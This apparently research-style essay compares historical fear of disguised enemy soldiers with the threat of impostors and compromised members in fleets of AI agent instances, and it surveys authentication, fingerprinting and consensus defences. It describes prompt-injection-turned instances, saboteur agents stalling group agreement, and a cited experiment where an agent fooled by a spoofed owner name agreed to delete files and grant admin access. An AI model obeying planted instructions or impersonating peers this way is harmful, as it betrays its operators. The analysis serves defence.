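Russian paratroopers landed at an airfield on the north-western edge of Kyiv in the first hours of the invasion, on 24 February 2022. The Indian broadcaster NDTV traces the city's fear of disguised Russians to that landing. As with the German paratroopers of 1944, people had good reason to think enemy troops were behind their lines, and could easily come to fear enemies who looked like neighbours.

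The direct harm is hard to establish because nearly all the evidence comes from one side in the middle of a battle. Kalatur (2022), in *Росіяни в чужій формі розстріляли бійців на КПП біля Василькова*, quotes a Ukrainian statement about Vasylkiv, a town with a military airfield south of Kyiv. According to the statement, Russians in police uniform drove up to a checkpoint in a car with flashing lights and shot the soldiers there, while a second group approached by truck from another direction. If this is accurate, the attackers were real impostors and they killed people. But the statement gives no death toll, and fighting for the airfield was still going on when it came out.

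Ukrainian forces may have mistakenly killed three of their own soldiers in Kyiv's Obolon district on the morning of 25 February. The men wore Ukrainian uniform, and the forces announced that they were Russian saboteurs. The encyclopedia article *Battle of Kyiv (2022)* records a later claim that the three could have been soldiers of Ukraine's 72nd Mechanized Brigade. The fact-checking website Myth Detector investigated what is apparently the same story and called it false. It found that the screenshots in which Ukrainian members of parliament seemed to admit the error were forgeries, and it cited two Ukrainian officials who said the dead men were saboteurs.

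The forgery removes one reason to believe that the men were Ukrainian, but it does not show who they were. The officials would have wanted to deny such a mistake, and in the first hours they may not have known what had happened. Russia also had an obvious interest in spreading the story, true or false. The deaths therefore cannot safely be counted as harm done by impostors or as harm caused by the search for them.

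The size of the threat is equally uncertain. Mykola Zhyrnov, head of Kyiv's military administration, said that the authorities had detained 127 saboteurs in the city since the invasion began, including 14 groups, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *127 Saboteurs Detained In Kyiv*. That figure counts arrests, and without knowing how many of those detained turned out to be Russian agents, nobody can say whether it reflects the number of saboteurs or how hard the authorities searched. Colonel Sheen's inflated figures from 1945 are a good reason for caution.

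Ukrainians used some of the same checks as the Americans had. The best-known spoken test was the word *palianytsia*, a kind of bread, which Russians tend to mispronounce. The test is quick and needs no equipment, but it only tests speech, so a Ukrainian working for Russia would pass it easily. Villages had a better method. Viktor Chelovan, who commanded a special forces unit, told NDTV that his agents lived among the villagers, who called the unit when strangers appeared. Unlike the sentries of 1944, villagers know almost everyone around them and can notice an outsider without a password. However, they may also suspect families fleeing the fighting, who are strangers too.

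The checkpoints must have slowed traffic, but fear of impostors was not the only reason for them. Zhyrnov described them as the basis of the city's fortifications and barriers. Kyiv was expecting an armoured attack and would have blocked its roads anyway, much as the Allies would have controlled the Meuse crossings without Skorzeny. Some of the reports of saboteurs were probably true, but many were probably rumours. The evidence does not show whether the saboteurs or the search for them did more harm.

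### What made precautions expensive

Precautions did the most harm where a group depended on the people it suspected. The American army in 1944 needed its own drivers to keep driving, and ISAF needed the Afghans to take over the war. Cancelling patrols protected coalition soldiers but delayed the work that would have let them go home.

Doubt about a soldier was also easier to settle in the Ardennes, where a telephone call or someone who recognised him could clear him in a few hours. After that he was as trustworthy as anyone else. No such check could clear an Afghan partner, because his past good behaviour was only weak evidence of how he would act later. The coalition had to keep posting guards or limit contact with its partners.

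People in Kyiv had no reliable figure for the number of attackers, so they searched more widely and for longer, with no obvious point at which to stop. The Americans in 1944 had also lacked a reliable figure. They overestimated the number of infiltrators and kept looking after most had gone home.

Karbala counts against the idea that suspicion usually does more harm than the attack. The direct harm was severe, the known precautions were modest, and American commanders expanded joint work elsewhere because their strategy depended on it. Afghanistan supports the idea only in part. Precautions there disrupted a whole training programme, but the attackers had also killed dozens of soldiers, far more than Skorzeny's teams did. Operation Greif looks unusual mainly because its infiltrators achieved so little. An army can also decide how much disruption it will accept from its own precautions, and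 after Karbala the Americans chose to accept more risk instead.

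## What it would mean to impersonate one of many identical AI instances

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, opens with an imagined AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a computer network. Each running copy is an instance. Together they form a fleet, which is many instances of one model working for the same operator or purpose. If an outsider could pass for an eighteenth copy, the others might have to check one another, as American soldiers did in December 1944.

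The argument from 1944 to such a fleet has three premises:

1. An adversary can produce something that the fleet takes for one of its own.
2. The fleet's members cannot cheaply tell the difference.
3. Once they suspect impostors, their precautions cost far more than the impostors do.

If all three are true, impersonation would slow a fleet of AI instances much as it slowed an army. The third can fail even when impostors get in easily, as it did at Karbala. The second and third hardly matter unless the first is true, and whether it is depends on what the instances have in common and what the adversary uses to imitate them.

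### What the instances share

These agents run on a large language model, which consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Every instance in a fleet uses the same weights, so the instances share everything that training put there, including facts, writing habits and tendencies such as refusing certain requests.

The seventeen instances do not share their inputs. One may be reading error logs while another rewrites a settings file, and each keeps its own memory of what it has done. They may also have different permissions, so that only one can restart a router. Each can have its own key, a secret number that proves its identity to other computers. Permissions and keys usually belong to the software around the model and do not come from training.

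How much a new copy shares with the original depends on what is copied. *How to Count AIs* points out that a developer can copy the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or the whole conversation so far. A copy of the whole conversation starts with the same memories as the original and differs only from then on.

Instances with the same weights can behave differently if their context or instructions differ, so odd behaviour is weak evidence of an impostor. Nor is normal behaviour strong evidence of loyalty, since two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals.

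### Four kinds of false or compromised instance

An adversary could interfere with the fleet of seventeen in at least four ways.

| Case | Example | Has the fleet's weights? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message | Somebody posts "Instance 12 here, the update is safe to install" in the fleet's shared channel | No model needed | Impostor |
| Imitation by a different model | The adversary tells another company's model to write like the fleet and join its discussion | No | Impostor |
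| Stolen copy | The adversary copies the weights, runs them on his own computers and connects the result to the fleet | Yes | Impostor |
| Manipulated instance | Instance 12 reads an error report containing planted instructions and follows them | Yes | Turned member |

A forged message is the easiest of these methods. *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of an adversary who poses as a coordinating agent and issues false commands to the rest. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers impersonated an agent's human owner, rather than another agent, by changing only the display name on a chat account. In the channel where the agent already knew the owner, it compared account numbers and noticed the deception. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and went along with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access.

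A different model that imitates the fleet's style is the closest match to Skorzeny's men. A stolen copy of the fleet's own model has no counterpart in 1944, because the Germans could take an American's jacket and papers but could not duplicate the man and his memories.

Stealing the weights may also be unnecessary. If the fleet runs on a model that its developer sells to the public, the adversary can rent an instance of the same model and use its answers to impersonate a member in conversation.

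A stolen or rented copy is still an impostor, because belonging to a fleet depends on whom an instance works for as well as on its weights. If the model has been trained to refuse to help with sabotage, an adversary has to deceive the copy or retrain it, and retraining changes the weights.

The manipulated instance is a genuine member with its own memory, permissions and keys. *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for groups of agents, calls this method indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants misleading content in material that an agent reads while it works. Such an instance would pass every identity check, like the Afghan policemen who shot their instructors. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the general point that credentials can show which model is running and who issued them, but not that the agent is still doing what its principal wants.

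### Why trivia questions fail

The sentries' baseball questions tested whether a soldier had grown up in America. The closest thing a model has to a childhood is its training, and a stolen copy has had exactly the same training.

The likelihood ratio from the sentries' problem makes this precise. A language model gives each possible answer with some probability, which depends on its weights and its context, meaning everything in its input at that moment. Let P(a | q, w, c) be the probability of answer a to question q, given weights w and context c. If a fleet member has context c and a stolen copy has context c′, the likelihood ratio for any answer is

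P(a | q, w, c′) / P(a | q, w, c)

For a question about baseball, or anything else the model learned in training, the context makes little difference to the answer, so the ratio is close to 1 whatever the answer is, as it was for an Afghan policeman's identity card. Asking a hundred such questions hardly helps, because multiplying ratios of 1 together still gives 1.

Only a question about something in c that is missing from c′ can separate the two. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) prove a related result using an agent that asks its partner for a password stored in its configuration, where all its instances can read it. An imitator that has never met the agent fails, however good its imitation. If the imitator can talk to a genuine instance beforehand, it asks for the password and then passes every time.

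A password can't expose an impostor who knows it, and Schulz's team knew the one at the Meuse bridge. In a fleet, one manipulated instance could reveal a secret that all the others rely on. A password in the system prompt is also useless if the adversary copied the prompt along with the weights. Questions about shared memories fail for the same reason. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that two copies can hold identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, though only one has authority to continue the work. The secret has to be something the adversary has not copied, such as a key that the model never sees.

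### Can models recognise their own writing?

An impostor running on a different model might be detectable from its writing. If instances could recognise text from their own weights, they could reject such an impostor without a shared secret. This would not work against a stolen copy, which writes exactly as the genuine instances do.

Early studies disagreed about whether models can recognize their own text. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one group found in 2024 that models had some ability to do this, while another found that they just chose whichever answer looked best.

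*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 texts, 200 written by each. When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82% correct on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500, though always answering no would have scored 90%. When asked to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10.3% of the time on the shorter texts and 10.9% on the longer ones, where guessing would score 10%. On the longer texts, nearly 98% of their choices were OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts.

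*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set models an easier task and reported better results. The models only had to choose which family a text came from, and many recognised their own family's text more than 90% of the time. But a model that always named its own family would score 100% on this measure. On a measure that also penalises false claims, where a perfect score is 1, GPT models scored only 0.37 at recognising their own mathematical answers. Models identified text from models released before their training data ended with 34% accuracy, and text from newer models with 15%. If all five families in the study were on the list, random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

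In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. In one version of the test, a model saw two texts and chose the one it had written. In the other, it saw a single text and said whether it had written it. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both.

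Models tended to pick whichever text they judged better as their own. They did well against weaker writers and often worse than chance against stronger ones. The researchers therefore estimated how each model would do against a rival that people's votes rated equally strong.

| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
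| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| Average of the models compared | 60% | 54% |

The right-hand column is closer to a fleet's situation, because a message normally arrives without a genuine one to compare it with. In that column, most models did only slightly better than guessing. The preference for good writing also helps an adversary, since an impostor running on a stronger model than the fleet's would be more likely to pass as a member.

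Sharing the same weights does not seem to help much in spotting machine-written text either. Of the 15 models in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), only four were significantly better at detecting their own texts than texts by other models of the same generation.

The weights may still contain more information than the answers show. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a simple classifier used a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to tell the model's own news summaries from human ones. It did this very well, even when the summaries were short. An operator could read the activations of his own model. But a model's summary is much easier to tell from a journalist's than from another model's deliberate imitation.

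### Catching an imitator in conversation

Mitropolsky and colleagues tested deliberate imitation. A model questioned an unknown partner for as long as it liked, then said whether the partner was the same model as itself. The partner was either another copy or a different model told to imitate it. The researchers ran 2,160 trials across nine models, and guessing would have been right half the time. These were the results for three of the strongest models.

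| Questioner | Genuine copies accepted | Imitations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | 22 of 40 by Gemini 3.1 Pro; 0 of 40 by GPT-5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 of 40 | 23 of 40 by Claude Opus 4.6; 12 of 40 by GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | 36 of 38 by Gemini 3.1 Pro; 39 of 40 by Claude Opus 4.6 |

Opus accepted almost every genuine copy, but also every imitation by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 caught 96% of the imitators only because it rejected nearly everyone, including 32 of 39 copies of itself (82%). Its verdict that a partner was an outsider therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A fleet that acted on such verdicts would shut out most of its own members.

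Opus caught only 1 of 25 imitations by Gemini when it was told to ignore style and claims about identity, and to judge its partner by how it handled a substantive task. Most of its earlier success had therefore come from cues that an imitator can learn to copy. When Gemini could talk to a genuine Opus first, it learned those cues well enough that Opus could no longer reliably tell it from a copy of itself. But some imitators exaggerated what they had seen and became easier to catch.

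These samples are small, and companies have released stronger models since. Newer models may be better at questioning, but also at imitation. The imitators also had no special training for the game, which a serious adversary could provide.

### Identifying a model from its text

Newer models are much better at identifying the source of an ordinary text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They asked five models to name the writer of each text without a list of candidates, so there is no fixed chance level. The best three named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 2025 results were near random, although naming a company is easier than choosing one model out of ten.

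The five models almost never identified recent models exactly. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five, named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. An adversary could therefore expect to pass this kind of test by using a different model from the company that made the fleet's model.

A model from another company may also pass as Claude. The best three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Nobody had told Kimi K3 to pretend to be Claude. If its developers did train it on Claude's text, it picked up Claude's style as a side effect, and an adversary could train a model the same way to imitate Claude on purpose.

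Specialised tools compare texts more systematically, but they too have the most trouble with closely related models. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that learns how each family of models writes. The tool named the right family for 74% of texts when the subject and the model version were both new to it. It also traced every distilled model tested to the model whose outputs it was trained on. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), the errors were concentrated between two models of the same family.

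*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites studies in which researchers could tell apart models that differed only in their random starting numbers or the order of their training data. This suggests that an operator could sometimes detect a stolen copy if the adversary had retrained it, but not if he had left it unchanged.

### What a behavioural fingerprint can establish

An operator can also test an instance with prepared questions instead of waiting for it to write something. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses questions whose answer is a single token, a short piece of text such as a word. Asking the same question many times shows how often a model gives each answer, and the pattern over several questions works as a fingerprint. Across 165 models, fingerprints identified the right model family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

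The same fingerprints can be used to check a model's claimed identity. With the full set of questions, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, so it could be set to reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of false ones. A rejection then has a likelihood ratio of about 13 (92.7 divided by 7.3). That is respectable evidence, but the ratio is slightly below the 14 a sentry needed to detain a man in the main 1944 example. Also, none of the false models in this test had been designed to copy the right fingerprint.

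A fingerprint that works well in development may do worse on new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes one based on how services count the tokens in a question. It worked perfectly on the models used to design it. On new pairs of models, it could give a verdict only half the time, and when it did, it found only half of the related pairs.

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents a similar test for AI agents that write software. The test can identify which registered model an agent most resembles and flag an agent that matches none of them. It cannot prove that two models have the same weights. It also cannot authenticate everything between the questioner and the model that answers, so an adversary could forward the questions to a genuine copy and pass its answers off as his own. Mitropolsky and colleagues had to rule this out in their experiment by letting an imitator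 talk to a genuine copy only before the questioning began.

If the impostor is a stolen or rented copy, the first premise is true of any check that relies on what an instance writes. If it is a different model, the premise is often true, but this depends heavily on which model is imitating which, and a good fingerprint test would expose a careless choice of model. Whether a forged message succeeds depends mainly on whether the instances check where it came from, and much less on how well it imitates their style.

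## What it costs machines to check identity and loyalty

Style is poor evidence of where a message came from. Digital signatures, which are decades older than language models, are much better evidence. They make the second premise, that a fleet's members cannot easily tell the difference, mostly false for impostors, but it remains true for turned members, who sign with genuine keys.

### Signing a fresh number

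A digital signature depends on two linked numbers called keys. An instance keeps one secret and gives the other, its public key, to everyone. It uses the secret key and the exact text of a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the secret key.

Suppose that something contacts Instance 3 and claims to be Instance 12. Instance 3 can test the claim with a challenge-response exchange:

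1. Instance 3 sends a large random number that it has never used before.
2. The software around Instance 12 signs the number with Instance 12's secret key and sends back the signature.
3. Instance 3 checks the signature with Instance 12's public key.

A valid signature proves that something able to use Instance 12's secret key signed the number after Instance 3 chose it. An adversary who recorded yesterday's exchange cannot replay it, because yesterday's signature was for a different number. A German who overheard the password in 1944 could use it for the rest of the day, but the secret key is never sent. A stolen copy of the model cannot produce a valid signature either, provided the operator kept the key out of the weights and the prompt.

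The exchange does not stop a relay attack, in which the adversary forwards Instance 3's number to the real Instance 12 and passes the signature back. The number is fresh and the signature is genuine, but Instance 3 is connected to the adversary.

The two sides usually prevent this by agreeing on a temporary encryption key before the test. Instance 12 then signs a record of that agreement together with the random number. An adversary in the middle has to make a separate agreement with each side, so the signature he gets from Instance 12 does not match his agreement with Instance 3. He can still relay or block their encrypted messages, but he cannot read or change them.

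Instances can also sign each message together with the recipient's name and a serial number, which lets the recipient detect duplicates. A forged message such as "Instance 12 here, the update is safe to install" then fails the signature check.

### Certificates, expiry and revocation

Instance 3 must also check that the public key belongs to Instance 12. In a fleet of 10,000, it could store the other 9,999 keys, but it would have to update the list whenever the operator started a new copy. Certificates avoid this. A certificate is a short statement that a particular public key belongs to Instance 12, signed by an authority the whole fleet trusts, usually a server run by the operator. Instance 12 sends its certificate with its signature, and Instance 3 needs to store only the authority's public key.

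A certificate can also list its expiration date and what Instance 12 may do. An impostor could fill in a blank trip ticket in 1944, but nobody can write a valid certificate without the authority's secret key.

An adversary who steals Instance 12's key passes every check until the authority revokes the certificate and tells the rest of the fleet. That requires somebody to notice the theft. Short-lived credentials limit the damage even if nobody does. If a certificate lasts an hour, the thief can use it for an hour at most, unless he can also renew it. If 10,000 instances renew every hour, the authority issues about three certificates a second. Renewing every five minutes raises this to about 33 a second, which is still a modest load for a server.

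### Checking the machine as well

A stolen copy could ask the authority for its own certificate, but hardware attestation lets the authority refuse. Each of the operator's computers has a chip containing a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if any part of the software does. The chip signs this fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the authority. The authority issues a certificate only if the fingerprint matches approved software and the chip belongs to one of the operator's machines.

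The same weights running on the adversary's computer therefore get no certificate. This holds only if the manufacturer has protected the chips and the approved software has no serious security flaws. Certification does not help against a manipulated instance, which runs approved software on the right machine.

### The cost of checking 1,000 messages a second

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 instances, each sending one message every ten seconds, sends 1,000 messages a second. Checking the signature on a message could plausibly take 50 microseconds with common methods on current processors. If another instance also reads every message to judge whether it serves the fleet's purpose, each reading might take two seconds.

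| | Signature check | Content check |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed time per message | 50 microseconds | 2 seconds |
| Work per second of traffic | 0.05 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| Resources fully occupied | 5% of one processor core | 2,000 instances |

Checking identity takes a twentieth of one processor core, while checking content takes a fifth of the fleet. The difference in money is probably even larger, because large models normally run on specialised chips that cost far more than an ordinary core. The checking times are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If signatures took ten times as long to check, they would still need only half a core, and if judging a message took a tenth of a second, the work would still occupy 100 instances.

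If every message went to every other instance, each instance would have to check about 1,000 signatures a second, which would take 500 cores across the fleet. A shared gateway that checks each message once before passing it on would avoid most of this work.

A machine can check a digital signature in microseconds, while forging one without the key would take far longer than any adversary has. Loyalty is harder to check, because a manipulated instance can write a plausible reason for a harmful request about as easily as another instance can read it. Whoever judges the request also needs to know the circumstances, since deleting a log file may be routine maintenance or an attempt to hide evidence.

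Content checks are also wrong much more often. Suppose that one of the 10,000 instances has been turned and sends only hostile messages, and that the judges flag 90% of hostile messages and 1% of harmless ones, as in the example of the American sentries. They would flag about ten harmless messages every second and one hostile message every eleven seconds, so more than 99% of the alarms would be false. Investigating each alarm for 30 seconds would occupy about 300 more instances.

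Valid signatures do not reduce these errors. The trade site Enterprise Security Tech describes security guidance that includes scenarios where compromised agents approve payments, alter contracts or steal data while looking legitimate in the audit logs.

### Judging fewer messages

The fleet could save most of this effort by reading only some of its messages. Reading a random one in a hundred would take just 20 instances. But on average the turned member would send 100 messages, over about 17 minutes, before a judge saw one, and a single message might be enough to do the damage. Reading the messages that ask for something dangerous makes more sense. If those are 2% of the total, 40 instances can judge them all.

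Permissions can reduce the number further. If Instance 12 may only read logs, the software can check a list and refuse its request to restart a router, whatever the instance's motive. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data, makes such checks easier. Each request now names the tool in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the request without reading the rest of it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

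Narrow permissions can also block a genuine instance when it needs to do something its operator did not foresee. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when its actions are hard to predict. They leave the question open.

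Operators often ask a person to approve the difficult cases. According to *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, people who receive too many of these requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. In the example, 2% of the messages is 20 a second. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, the operator would need 600 people working at once.

### When genuine instances fail the check

Genuine instances can fail identity checks for innocent reasons, as American soldiers did when they lost touch with their units. An instance that loses its connection to the authority cannot renew its certificate, and the others will reject it once the certificate expires.

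Until then, the others can still check its signatures because they already have the authority's public key, but they cannot find out whether the authority has revoked the certificate since they last heard from it. The operator can let routine work continue during the outage and hold back dangerous actions until the connection returns. If instances renew one-hour certificates every 30 minutes, each can keep working for at least half an hour without the authority. A longer failure of the authority would stop the whole fleet, and an adversary might attack the authority for that reason, so the operator needs a backup.

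Expired credentials also bring back the base-rate problem. If one of 10,000 instances is an impostor, and 1% of the genuine instances have an expired certificate at any moment, the fleet would reject about 100 genuine instances along with the impostor.

But these false alarms waste much less time than those of 1944. If renewing a certificate takes two seconds, the 100 genuine instances lose 200 seconds in total, while Brigadier General Clarke alone reportedly lost five hours. The impostor cannot renew, because the authority has never recognised its machine or its key. False alarms would take much longer if the operator had people investigate every expired certificate as an attack.

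Protocols already allow for expired or missing credentials. An MCP server must return a standard error code when a credential has expired, and the client can then obtain a new one. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that give one another tasks, lets an agent pause a task while it waits for a missing credential or a human approval. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, adds that the new credential should be sent through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read a credential passed along it.

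### False reports against genuine instances

An adversary who cannot pass as a member may still be able to exploit revocation by reporting real members as compromised and getting them locked out. If the fleet revokes any instance that another member accuses, a single compromised member sending one accusation every ten seconds could remove 1,000 loyal instances, a tenth of the fleet, in under three hours.

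Signatures help here because the accuser has to sign the report. An instance that accuses hundreds of others soon attracts attention, and the operator can limit how many reports it may make. The fleet can also require evidence. If Instance 12 sent a harmful request, the request has its signature, which nobody without its key could have forged. A report without such evidence should count for little. Somebody still has to judge the content of a signed request, since Instance 12 may have had a good reason for sending it, but only disputed messages need this review.

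The fleet also has milder options than revoking the key. It can take away the accused instance's most dangerous permissions while another instance looks into the report, or replace the accused instance with a fresh copy that has not read the planted instructions. An army could not replace a suspected soldier with an identical one. Replacement wastes little if the instance had just started, but much more if it had hours of unsaved work. It also fails if the fresh copy inherits a memory that contains the planted instructions. The fleet could require several accusers instead of one, but it would then face the harder problem of reaching agreement among members who may themselves be unreliable.

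### Systems without keys

All of this assumes that each instance has its own key, but many AI systems have something weaker or nothing at all. The main software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, but the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes access control optional. A client that uses access control over the web attaches a bearer token, a string of characters that stands for its permissions, to every request. The server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server.

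A bearer token works for anyone who has it, much like a wartime password. According to NIST, presenting one does not prove that the sender is its rightful owner, and people often leave tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces the risk by also requiring the client to sign with a secret key.

NIST also warns that people commonly give agents their own login details, which makes it hard to tell who did what. Similarly, if a fleet shared one key, nobody could distinguish Instance 12 from Instance 3, and revoking the key after a theft would lock out all 10,000 instances.

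A2A's weak point is the agent card, a file that lists an agent's address and abilities. An adversary can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that other agents send their work to him. Version 0.3 (July 2025) allowed publishers to sign their cards, and version 1.0 (around March 2026) set out exactly how to sign and check them. But AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of one A2A framework, describes both signing and checking as optional. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT*, a draft proposal from February 2026, lists a lack of cryptographic identity checks as a limitation of current A2A implementations. That is probably too sweeping, since signed cards already existed, but it is true of any system whose developers do not use them.

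Surveys of MCP servers show more clearly how common the gaps are. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used security search engines to find 7,973 live servers and recorded how each checked its clients.

| Method | Servers | Share | What the client has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% | Nothing |
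| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% | The token or key |
| OAuth, a standard for granting access after a login | 2,428 | 30.45% | A token issued for the purpose |

Most of the unprotected servers in a random sample were tests and demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one let anyone read more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. In 96.6% of the servers, the way new clients registered themselves automatically was flawed. The researchers had chosen only servers that offered automatic registration, so the share of all OAuth servers with such flaws may be lower. MCP's July release deprecated the usual method of automatic registration, which still works for now.

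These figures describe servers that face the public internet, and a private fleet could be better or worse protected. They do show that people don't always use a good standard properly. Model Context Protocol's release post reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. Most of the work of checking identity is therefore probably in setting the system up, and the operator does most of that only once. An operator who starts every instance himself can give each one a key from the beginning, so the lack of keys in many current systems is weak evidence that fleets must go without them.

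Agents from different organisations are harder to check because they may share no authority. A signed A2A card can show that its contents are unchanged, but, as Ghumare points out, the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. A2A has no standard registry where a client could look this up.

Standards bodies have only begun to work on agent identity. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). In the concept paper from the same month, Booth and colleagues propose adapting existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. They also ask basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an AI agent and how to issue and revoke its keys.

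*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk planned for November, says the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST intends to produce a practical guide, but it is still collecting comments, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge. The project will begin with agents inside a single enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. For those external agents, the second premise is still largely true of impostors too.

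## How groups of AI agents respond to impostors and warnings

Signatures can keep most outsiders out of a fleet, but a member with a genuine key can still lie to the others. Whether the fleet then suffers as the American army did depends on the third premise, that suspicion harms a group far more than the impostors do. Computer scientists worked out part of that harm long before language models existed.

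### Agreeing on an order when some generals lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagined an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends each of his lieutenant generals an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants tell one another by messenger what order they received. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may say anything. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

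With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible. Suppose that Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He must obey a loyal commander, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must always obey the order he received. A traitorous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

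A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received and then follows the majority, so the others outvote a single liar. In general, f traitors require at least 3f + 1 generals, so three traitors require ten. Nine are too few because, if nine generals could cope with three traitors, three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of three of the nine, which is impossible.

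Signatures remove this limit. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants will discover this when they exchange copies, and they can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. The loyal generals can therefore agree no matter how many traitors there are. But a traitorous commander can still sign a single bad order, and the loyal lieutenants will all obey it.

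Agreement also takes a lot of messages. To cope with up to f traitors, a group of n generals may have to pass an order through f + 1 steps and send up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. For ten generals with up to three traitors among them, that is 3,024 messages, compared with nine if the commander told everyone directly. Without signatures, the generals send all of these messages even if everyone is loyal. With signatures, each lieutenant passes on a given order only once, so ten loyal generals need 81 messages.

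A fleet would rarely bear even that burden, because most of its messages concern two instances and a task. The whole group has to agree only on shared decisions, such as whether to install an update or expel a member.

### What one bad agent does to a group

Groups of language models often just talk until they agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well this works with two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each honest agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of those starting numbers. The agents had no preference about which number the group chose.

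Even without any bad agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. When one to four saboteurs were added to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, a single saboteur was enough to make the success rate collapse. Usually the group ran out of time, and the saboteurs seldom got it to accept a wrong number. The voting rule made it easier to stall the group, because two-thirds of all the agents had to vote to stop. With four saboteurs among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round.

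The structure of a group affects how much harm a bad member can do. In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), researchers hid malicious agents in groups with different structures and tested the groups on six sets of tasks. On open-ended writing tasks, groups without a coordinator were harmed most. In groups with a coordinator, an ordinary member could do less damage, but a malicious coordinator could do a great deal. Agents that only caused delays hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy does not measure lost time, which was the main harm in 1944.

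Some defences against bad agents rely on a leader, which gives an adversary an obvious target. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes systems in which a leader gathers the others' answers and proposes a decision. If the leader is malicious and cannot win a majority, the group has to start again with a new one. An adversary who controls several leaders in a row can therefore keep delaying the decision. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises another defence for relying on agents to report their own confidence, since a dishonest agent can claim to be certain.

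### Warning a group that has no impostor

To separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of sabotage, researchers have to warn a group about impostors when it has none. At least two experiments have done this.

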